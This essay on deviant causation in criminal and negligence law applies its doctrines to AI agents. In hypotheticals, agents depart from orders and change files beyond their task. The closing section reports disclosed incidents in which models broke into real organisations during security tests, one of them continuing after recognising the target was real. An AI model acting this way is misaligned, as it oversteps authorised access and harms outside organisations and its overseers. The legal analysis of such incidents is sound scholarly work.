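- **Same kind of harm, not too remote.** The harm is of the kind he intended, and it isn't "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on his liability or the seriousness of his offence.

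Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, explains the remoteness test with a standard example. A man shoots at his victim and misses. The victim runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano that movers are hoisting falls and kills him. According to Robinson, everyone agrees that the shooter is guilty only of attempted murder.

In each case below, the victim would have lived if the defendant hadn't fired. Robinson gives the verdicts on the first and last cases, and the other verdicts are predictions.

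| How the victim dies | Is it too remote or accidental? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bullet misses his heart and pierces a lung | No | Murder |
| The bullet bounces off a rock and hits him | Probably not | Murder |
| The bullet dislodges a boulder, which crushes him | Could go either way | Murder or attempted murder |
| The shot stampedes the pigs | Probably | Attempted murder |
| He flees and a piano falls on him | Yes | Attempted murder |

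The verdict in the pig case depends on the facts. If the victim had been standing in a crowded pig pen, any gunshot would have been likely to cause a stampede, and a jury might convict the shooter of murder.

Robinson thinks the drafters made a conceptual error by putting the remoteness test among the rules about the defendant's state of mind. The rule applies only when "the actual result" is outside the defendant's purpose. If the result is the victim's death, the gunman got what he intended and the remoteness test doesn't apply. For the test to apply, the result has to include the manner of death. But then death from a pierced lung is a different result from death from a pierced heart, and a jury has to decide whether they are the same "kind" of harm, with no guidance on what "kind" means. Philosophers had a similar difficulty in saying how detailed the gunman's plan was.

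Murder doesn't normally require an intention to kill in a particular way, although a crime defined as killing by poison would. Robinson would therefore make remoteness part of the definition of causation, so that the defendant's conduct must be a but-for cause of the result and the result must not be too remote or accidental. The jury wouldn't need to decide whether the defendant was aiming at the heart. Robinson reports that 43 American jurisdictions have rejected the code's causation section, but he recommends its remoteness wording to all of them.

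### The wrong victim and the wrong route

The exception for a different victim is a version of *transferred intent*. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a man who shoots at his business partner but kills a bystander, and cite a Missouri case from 1932. The Utah Code's *Culpability Generally* applies the same doctrine to property as well as people.

A killing can depart from the killer's plan in who dies or in how the death happens, but only the second can reduce murder to an attempt. Murder is the killing of any human being, so the victim's identity doesn't matter. Hitting the wrong person also doesn't weaken the link between the shot and the death, since the bullet kills a bystander as directly as it would have killed the intended victim. When the death happens in a strange way, that link can be so weak that the death no longer seems to be the defendant's doing.

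Prosecutors would not need the doctrine to convict the nephew who mistakes his uncle for an informer. He is guilty of murder because he intended to kill the man in front of his car and did.

The victim and the route can both differ from what was intended. Robinson changes the piano case so that the person who runs away and dies under the piano is a bystander who was standing next to the intended victim. He says everyone agrees that this isn't murder either. But a prosecutor could use the code's exception for a different victim, which contains no remoteness test. A defence lawyer could answer that the exception requires the victim to be the only difference, and here the route differed too. Robinson replies that some other difference always exists, so this reading would leave transferred intent with no cases to apply to. His own version avoids the problem by testing every result for remoteness.

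### A death later than the killer supposed

In *Meli v The Queen* (1954), a Privy Council appeal from what is now Lesotho, four men planned to kill a man and make his death look like an accident. They took him to a hut and struck him over the head. Thinking he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff, but he was still alive and died of exposure at the bottom.

Their lawyers argued that the guilty mind and the guilty act never coincided. The men intended to kill him when they struck the blows, but he died because they left him at the foot of the cliff. By then they thought he was already dead and so had no intention to kill. The judges refused to divide up "what was really one transaction" and upheld the murder convictions.

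The Fiji Court of Appeal (1968) extended this to killers who had no prearranged plan for disposing of the body. Three men attacked another man and threw him into a creek. Searchers found him almost two weeks after he disappeared, and doctors couldn't be certain how he had died, so he might have drowned. The judges held that this would still be murder if the men had inflicted grievous injuries intending to kill or seriously injure him, and had then thrown him in, thinking he was dead, as part of one indivisible course of conduct. It made no difference whether they decided to throw him in on the spur of the moment.

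These rulings help prosecutors only when the killer has already attacked with the required intention, so they don't cover a killer whose victim dies before the attack begins.

### Murderous Lover

Bernstein argues that deviant chains blur two legal distinctions, one of which is between an attempt and a completed crime. We usually think of an attempt as a crime whose intended result didn't happen. But in Bad Shot, the case of the two assassins, Assassin A's missed shot leads to the death he intended, and his guilty mind and guilty act coincide. He therefore seems to meet the conditions for the completed crime, although Bernstein counts his shot only as an attempt.

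The other distinction is between an attempt and mere preparation. In Bernstein's case Murderous Lover, Jane plans to poison Jacintha's drink, but she is so nervous while preparing the poison that she breaks the bottle. Jacintha soon slips on a splinter of the glass and dies from the fall. Bernstein says that Jane would only have been preparing to kill if Jacintha had survived, but that the law has to count her preparation as at least an attempt because Jacintha died. In Bad Driver, which resembles Chisholm's story, Jane accidentally runs Jacintha over on the way to buy a hatchet, and Bernstein draws the same conclusion.

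The argument about completed crimes assumes that criminal law requires only but-for causation. But Robinson says that criminal law has traditionally also required the conduct to be a "proximate" cause of the result, and the falling piano is the standard example of a case that fails this requirement. Bernstein also says that foreseeability, which limits liability for negligence, does not limit criminal liability. But a draft in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo 35* requires a result to be reasonably foreseeable "in its manner of occurrence". Under such rules, A's shot is an attempt, as Bernstein thinks it should be.

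Her argument about preparation doesn't fit the code's definition of attempt, which doesn't depend on whether the intended result occurs. The defendant must take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose. Such steps can include searching for the victim or possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances. Jane may therefore be guilty of attempted murder as soon as she mixes the poison, whether or not Jacintha slips. Driving to a shop is much weaker evidence of a purpose to kill, so Jane probably isn't guilty of an attempt in Bad Driver, even though Jacintha dies. Jane may still have committed a crime by driving carelessly.

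### Whether the remoteness test is enough

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak suggested a remoteness test to Bernstein, in nearly the same words as the code's. She considers it along with the broader idea of requiring non-deviant causation, and raises three objections.

Her first argument is that people should be liable for some deviant results, such as a death from a bullet that ricochets off a slab of marble. This defeats a rule that excludes every deviant chain, but the test handles her example well because a ricochet can depart from the plan without being too remote.

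She also worries that defendants will claim they never meant the death to happen in *that* way, and that nobody can check whether this is true. This is a real problem if the jury has to compare the result with a detailed plan, but it is much less serious in Robinson's version, where the jury looks at the connection between the shot and the death.

Her remaining objection, that nobody has found a principled line between deviant and normal causation, does count against the remoteness test. The test asks whether a death is too accidental to have a "just" bearing on someone's guilt, which amounts to asking whether it would be fair to convict him of it. Jurors can answer that about the pigs and the piano, but the test gives them no guidance about the falling boulder.

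A legal rule can be useful without being a definition if somebody has the authority to settle unclear cases. But jurors may settle them badly. Bernstein warns that intuitions about causes are easy to sway, and Rogers and colleagues found that dislike of a shooter can raise ratings of her intent.

Bernstein also considers whether lawyers could deny that causation passes along a chain. The shot would then cause the stampede and the stampede would cause the death, but the shot wouldn't cause the death. She objects that someone who hands a killer a gun contributes to the killing through such a chain.

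Some legislatures give jurors more guidance on causal chains that include other people's actions. New Jersey's statute (Justia, *Causal relationship between conduct and result*) excludes results that are too "dependent on another's volitional act". The commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes likewise separates differences due to natural events from those due to someone else's volitional conduct. This wording fits Bad Shot because Assassin B kills for his own reasons.

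Bernstein's Gang Shootout is a less decisive case. A member of one gang breaks an armed standoff by shooting at Jelena, the rival gang's leader, and misses. One of her own men shoots back, misses his target and kills her. Bernstein doesn't hold the first shooter responsible for the death, but a jury might, because anyone would expect return fire in a standoff.

### Directing an AI agent to do harm

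Suppose it is a crime to purposely disable another firm's website, and a man orders an AI agent to disable a rival's. The guilty mind has to be his, so the prosecution has to prove that he intended the harm, whatever the agent planned.

Criminal law has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through others who lack a guilty mind. Someone who gives a nurse a poisoned syringe and tells her that it contains medicine is guilty of murder if the injection kills the patient. The nurse is an "innocent agent", and the law treats the poisoner as if he had given the injection himself.

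Nobody can convict either the nurse or an AI agent, but the nurse is innocent because she doesn't know what she is doing. An AI agent might record in its plan that the order is illegal and then choose for itself how to carry it out. A human who did that would be an accomplice, guilty in his own right. The comparison supports convicting the man, but it doesn't show how to treat choices that the agent makes on its own.

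The man may be guilty of an attempt before the agent does anything. Under the code, a person attempts a crime if he does something with the purpose of causing the prohibited result "without further conduct on his part". Sending the order meets this test if the agent needs no more help from him. Soliciting an innocent agent can also be a substantial step, though a court would have to decide whether software counts as an innocent agent.

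If the harm occurs, whether the crime is still the man's depends on how far the agent departed from the order. The table applies the code's rules to several possibilities.

| The man's order | What happens | His likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Take the rival's site down, by any method | The agent uses a method he had never heard of | Guilty |
| Take it down by loading a broken configuration file | An outdated path crashes the monitor, and a safety routine shuts the site down | Probably guilty |
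| The same | The agent takes down another firm's site by mistake | Guilty, because only the property differs |
| The same | The attack fails, but an unconnected hacker notices it and takes the site down for his own reasons | Guilty of an attempt |
| The same | The agent disables the cooling in the building, and the fire that follows injures a technician | Didn't injure purposely, but may have been reckless |
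| Get our site to the top of the search results | The agent takes the rival's site down | Not guilty of this crime, because he lacked the purpose |

The second row shows how legal guilt can differ from intentional action. If the man had ordered that method and no other, and the agent had used a different one, the success would be deviant, like a lead agent's success when its sub-agent ignores instructions. The man would probably still be guilty, since someone who hires a killer to shoot a man can hardly defend himself by saying that the killer used poison.

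In a state with New Jersey's wording, he might argue that the result depended on "another's volitional act", namely the agent's choice of method. A court could reply that the agent isn't "another" in this sense, because the code's definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. A practical reason to reject the argument is that it would let people reduce their guilt by using agents that make more of the decisions.

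Under a 2024 Utah law, a person may be guilty of an offence if he commits it with the aid of generative AI, or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit it. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) describes the law as making users responsible for offences they prompt the technology to commit for them. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 131* also lets a judge treat the knowing use of AI as an aggravating factor at sentencing if the AI gave material assistance.

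Utah's section on AI doesn't specify how closely the AI has to follow the prompt. The state's rule on offences committed with the aid of a drone applies only if the person has the drone system under his control at the time. The AI section has no such condition, so a user could be guilty even if he had stopped supervising the agent. It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to "otherwise causes". Utah's general rule still requires the mental state that the offence specifies, which should protect someone whose harmless request leads to a crime.

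*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, treats causation, the mental element and who might be liable under separate headings. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the paper makes no proposals for reform but raises the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality, which would require some way of punishing them for crimes.

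PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes an example from the paper in which a company uses an autonomous system to communicate with investors and no human oversees individual statements. If a statement is false and the offence requires knowledge or intent, prosecutors may find that nobody at the company had the required mental state.

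## Civil liability for unforeseen harm and intervening causes

Civil courts can order a company to pay for harm that nobody there intended. Most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims, in which the person harmed has to show that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. The defendant's plan usually doesn't matter. When harm happens in an unusual way, courts compare that harm with the risk the defendant should have guarded against.

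### Factual cause and scope of liability

Bernstein lists five elements of negligence: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage. Cause in fact and proximate cause concern the causal chain.

The but-for test determines cause in fact, as in criminal law. Suppose a speeding driver hits a cyclist who swerved in front of the car. If a car travelling at the legal speed would have hit the cyclist too, the speeding wasn't a factual cause of the injury.

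On its own, this test would make people liable for far too much. In one of Bernstein's examples, Joe lets the tracks of his rollercoaster rust away. A child notices, runs off to tell someone, trips and dies. She would have lived if Joe had looked after the tracks, but he isn't legally responsible for her death.

Proximate cause, which English lawyers call remoteness, limits liability. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs, calls it "scope of liability" and limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of its examples, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so he isn't liable for the broken toe. Similarly, Joe was careless because a car might leave the rusted tracks,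 but the child died in a different kind of accident.

### The kind of harm and the manner of harm

The common rule is that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens doesn't. Bernstein explains Joe's case by saying that nobody could foresee the child's death "in that particular way". Taken literally, that would excuse almost everyone, since nobody foresees an accident in detail.

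The House of Lords applied this rule in Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow. Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded and severely burned one of them. He won because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

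The rule leaves room for disagreement about what counts as the same kind of harm. In Doughty v Turner (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash might have burned someone, but it didn't. A minute or two later, the cover reacted to the heat in a way nobody knew was possible, and the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different accident from a splash, so he lost. He would have won if the court had defined the kind of harm as "burns from the liquid".

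Bernstein discusses two American cases in which harm came about by an odd causal route. In Bunting v. Hogsett, an engine was travelling far above the speed limit. The engineer tried to prevent a collision with Bunting's train by reversing the throttle and shutting off the engine, then jumped. The collision happened anyway. It didn't injure Bunting immediately, but the jolt restarted the engine, which then struck and injured him. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in Bunting's favour.

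In Sundquist v. Madison Railways, a woman was in a streetcar accident that left her physically unharmed but traumatised. Months later, a streetcar bell frightened her so much that she tripped, and the fall paralysed her. She won her case against the railway.

Bernstein's claim that a defendant generally isn't liable when harm comes about in an unforeseeable way is too broad. Bunting is an ordinary application of the common rule, because the danger of a speeding engine is that it will hit people, and this one did. Sundquist is less typical. Bernstein considers such rulings unusual and thinks that neither the paralysis nor the way it came about was foreseeable. The best defence of the ruling is that the accident injured the woman's mind and this injury caused her fall. Courts often hold defendants liable for later injuries that an earlier one makes more likely, such as those from a fall on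 crutches.

In Bernstein's example Cardiac Arrest, the common rule conflicts with intuitions about deviance. Jacquise knows that Kaia is prone to heart attacks and jumps out to scare her. Kaia laughs, but the prank distracts her, she trips over a planter, and the surprise of tripping gives her a heart attack. Bernstein thinks this shouldn't count as negligence because the heart attack was deviantly caused. Under the common rule, Jacquise would probably be liable, because the risk of a heart attack from a sudden shock is what made the prank dangerous.

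### When someone else's act ends liability

An intervening cause is an event or act that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Lawyers call it a superseding cause if it ends the defendant's liability, as a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing often does. A knife manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will misuse its knives, but it generally isn't liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports this example from a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel chaired by a senior judge. The statement covers the private law of England and Wales and isn't binding.

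An intervening act doesn't end liability if the risk of that act made the conduct careless. In Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, although the owner had told him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator was liable even though the theft was a stranger's deliberate crime, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

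The Restatement also applies its scope-of-liability test to intervening acts and forces of nature. An intervening act meets the test if it is one of the dangers that a careful person would have guarded against, even if the act was wrongful or its details were unpredictable.

### The frozen greenhouse

Suppose that in the failed-service case, the web service shares a machine with a program that controls the heating in a customer's greenhouse. The agent again uses an out-of-date path and crashes the monitor. This time, the safety routine restarts every program on the machine. The web service comes back, but the heating program starts with its factory settings, and the customer's plants freeze overnight.

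The repair is a deviant success, as before. Whether the company that deployed the agent has to pay for the plants is a separate question, which a court could approach in these steps:

1. **Was the company careless?** It let the agent change any file on a machine that customers relied on. Suppose the court finds that a reasonable company would have restricted the agent to the web service's own files.
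2. **Did the carelessness make a difference?** With that restriction, the call would have failed and the monitor would have kept running, so it did. If the customer had complained only that the company trained its staff badly, and no employee could have prevented the crash, the claim would fail here.
3. **What risk made it careless?** The agent might change the wrong file and disrupt other programs, which would harm the customers who depended on them.
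4. **Is this harm of that kind?** It is, because the plants froze when a customer's heating program stopped working properly. Nobody needs to have foreseen the crash, the safety routine or the factory settings.
5. **Did anything intervene?** The safety routine responded automatically, as its designers intended, so no independent decision came between the agent's error and the harm.

The company's best argument is at the fourth step. If it could not have known that the machine controlled any heating, the foreseeable harm might be lost data and business, which isn't obviously the same kind of harm as frozen plants.

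The table predicts how the answer would change if different things happened after the crash.

| What happens after the monitor crashes | Is it within the risk? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The heating restarts with its factory settings | Yes | Liable |
| The heating is fine, but an engineer has a road accident on her way to repair the monitor | No, because any journey carries this risk | Not liable |
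| The heating is fine, but a business rival of the customer sneaks in and turns it off | Only if the monitor was there to detect intruders | Depends on the monitor's purpose |
| The heating restarts with its factory settings, and the customer ignores a frost warning | Yes | Liable for a reduced amount |

### Whether anyone can foresee what an agent does

Some legal scholars think this reasoning fails for AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a developer can't predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user can't predict which sequence of tool calls an agent will choose. It concludes that if neither can foresee the specific mechanism of harm, proximate cause becomes a legal fiction that courts apply in retrospect.

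The objection doesn't work against the common rule, which doesn't require anyone to foresee how the harm would happen. The Post Office couldn't have predicted the explosion either. A developer who can't predict which wrong file an agent will change may still know that it sometimes changes wrong files.

A better objection is that a general-purpose agent can cause so many kinds of harm that foreseeability stops limiting liability. Nearly everything an agent breaks is foreseeable if the kind of harm is "damage to somebody's computer system", but almost nothing is if the kind is "loss of heating through a restart". Hughes and Doughty show that judges already have to choose between such descriptions, but they will have to choose more often when one tool can write emails and run servers.

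*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes current law as relying on how much the user controls the output and how well the developer can foresee uses and harms. Courts can usually allocate responsibility if one of these is clear, but the paper argues that agents make both less clear.

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), it is hard to show that a user was negligent, because many of an agent's decisions are not foreseeable. Some are, however. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one. As people learn what agents tend to do wrong, more of the harm agents cause will become foreseeable to an ordinary user.

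### Whether the agent's own choice can intervene

Suppose the agent in the greenhouse case had considered restricting itself to the web service's files and decided against it. If a human contractor had made that choice, the company might argue that the contractor was to blame. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

An AI agent isn't a person, but its choice can still be an intervening cause that ends someone's liability, as a lightning strike can. The choice doesn't end liability if it was one of the risks that made the defendant careless. When a company gives an agent too much access, a bad choice nearly always is one of those risks, because the reason to restrict the agent is that it might choose badly.

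The UKJT reached a similar result. According to Freshfields, it recognised that an AI's autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, but that it isn't always clear who could be legally responsible for them. It concluded that a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm from such acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception again concerns the kind of act, not its details.

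What follows for each party depends on what that party did carelessly:

- **The developer** builds the model or the agent. Under the UKJT's statement, developers of narrowly targeted applications are more exposed than developers of general-purpose models, who are mostly less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If a bad actor misuses the AI, the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.
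- **The deployer** decides what the agent can reach and who watches it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's view that much depends on the degree of supervision that a company exercised or should have exercised.
- **The user** may be careless in the way he uses the agent. If he is the one harmed, a court may reduce his damages because he ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

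A developer might argue that the user's failure to step in was an intervening cause. *Operational Agency* (2026), which covers intellectual property infringement, rejects this argument when the developer's design prevents the user from seeing what sub-agents do. It also treats the AI's own infringing acts as the materialisation of the risk the developer created. A user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, although the developer might still be liable for contributing to the infringement.

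### Answering for an agent

Under vicarious liability, employers answer for their employees even when the employers themselves were careful. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how far American law on such relationships fits agents built on language models. The paper uses "principal" for the person or company that delegates a task.

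They think agency law fits AI agents imperfectly, because a legal agency relationship requires both sides to consent and current AI agents can't truly do so. The agents' behaviour can also change when someone rewords a prompt or adds irrelevant context. Many scholars therefore want courts to treat AI failures as product defects. Product liability is usually strict, meaning the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian note that this would expose AI providers to risks they can't quantify, because they don't know how customers will use their agents.

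Harm caused by a service, by contrast, usually leads to a negligence claim. Gabison and Xian think that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. A principal could then be liable in several ways:

- **Negligent selection:** the principal chose the agent for the task without reasonable checks.
- **Negligent supervision:** the principal didn't monitor or control the agent properly. Gabison and Xian think this theory is also the more likely one when the agent itself picks other agents for parts of the task.
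- **Vicarious liability:** the principal had enough control over the agent to answer for what it did within its role.

The basis for liability affects which routes to harm count. If the company's mistake was choosing an agent that often confuses file paths, the relevant risk is that the agent will confuse one, and the frozen plants fall within that risk. If the mistake was failing to watch the agent, the customer also has to show that someone watching would have stopped the call in time. Under vicarious liability, the company could have to pay even if it had chosen and watched the agent carefully.

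Vicarious liability is the least certain of these for AI. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that American courts could extend it to AI agents acting for designers or users. English law offers less support for this. Freshfields reports that employers remain liable for *employees'* use of AI, but the UKJT starts from the premise that an AI system can't itself be liable, so there is no wrong by the system for which an employer could be vicariously liable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a rule for designers, deployers and supervisors of AI agents, modelled on the American rule about negligence in selecting, training and supervising human agents.

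### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law, written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

The same section lets defendants present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. In the greenhouse case, the company couldn't argue that it owes nothing because the agent picked the path by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind, and might use the agent's surprising behaviour as evidence. The line between this argument and the forbidden defence isn't entirely clear, so courts will have to draw it.

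The law mainly prevents defendants from relying on an agent's autonomy alone to break the causal chain. It doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and a customer who sues in negligence still has to prove carelessness and a causal link.

### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. After a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

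A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider, among other things, any ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but there are two ways to make the last of these easier:

- If the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect", the court presumes that the defect caused it.
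- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. The first again turns on the kind of damage, so an odd route needn't defeat a claim.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Suppose a household agent is defective because of a security flaw, and a criminal uses the flaw to delete a family's photographs. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the family by blaming the criminal. This is stricter than the UKJT's approach to misuse, but the defect still has to be a cause of the damage, and the directive doesn't define causation. A court may reduce the compensation if the family's own fault contributed.

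The directive covers only claims by natural persons for death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a commercial grower couldn't claim for frozen plants, but someone with a heated greenhouse at home could. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect.

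### Three organisations and a misconfigured test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. As *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, a model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation.

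Anthropic's post doesn't discuss legal liability, but we can apply the ordinary rules to its account. The foreseeable risk was that a model with an open connection and instructions to break in would break into a real organisation. That is presumably why the test environment was meant to be isolated. The manner of the break-in differed each time.

| Model | What it did | Manner that was hard to foresee |
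|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company and reached several hundred rows of its data | The fictional target had the same name as a real web domain |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems | A security company's own scanner ran the software, which exposed the company's credentials |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | It couldn't reach the fictional target and searched elsewhere |

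Factual cause looks straightforward, since none of this could have happened without the open connection. Whether anyone was careless is more debatable. Anthropic says that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But it identified those measures in hindsight, and a court would ask what a reasonable laboratory would have done at the time.

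The models' own decisions are the most natural candidates for an intervening cause. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. Neither decision seems to break the chain of causation, because isolation is meant to protect outsiders from such decisions. If California law applied, AB 316 would also prevent Anthropic from using the models' autonomy as a defence. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. A claimant would welcome that description, because it places the fault in human preparations.

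The security company's claim is the hardest to win. Mythos 5 didn't know the company existed, and the company's scanner installed the software as part of its routine. But software offered to the public can run on any computer that installs it, so a court could treat strangers' computers as within the risk. Like the safety routine in the greenhouse case, the scanner's routine was not an independent decision.

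The organisations might still recover little. Negligence law often restricts claims for purely financial loss, and the European directive gives companies no claim at all. The organisations would also need evidence, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything before it told them. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the party that caused the incidents held the main record of them, and that the public accounts are largely self-reported.
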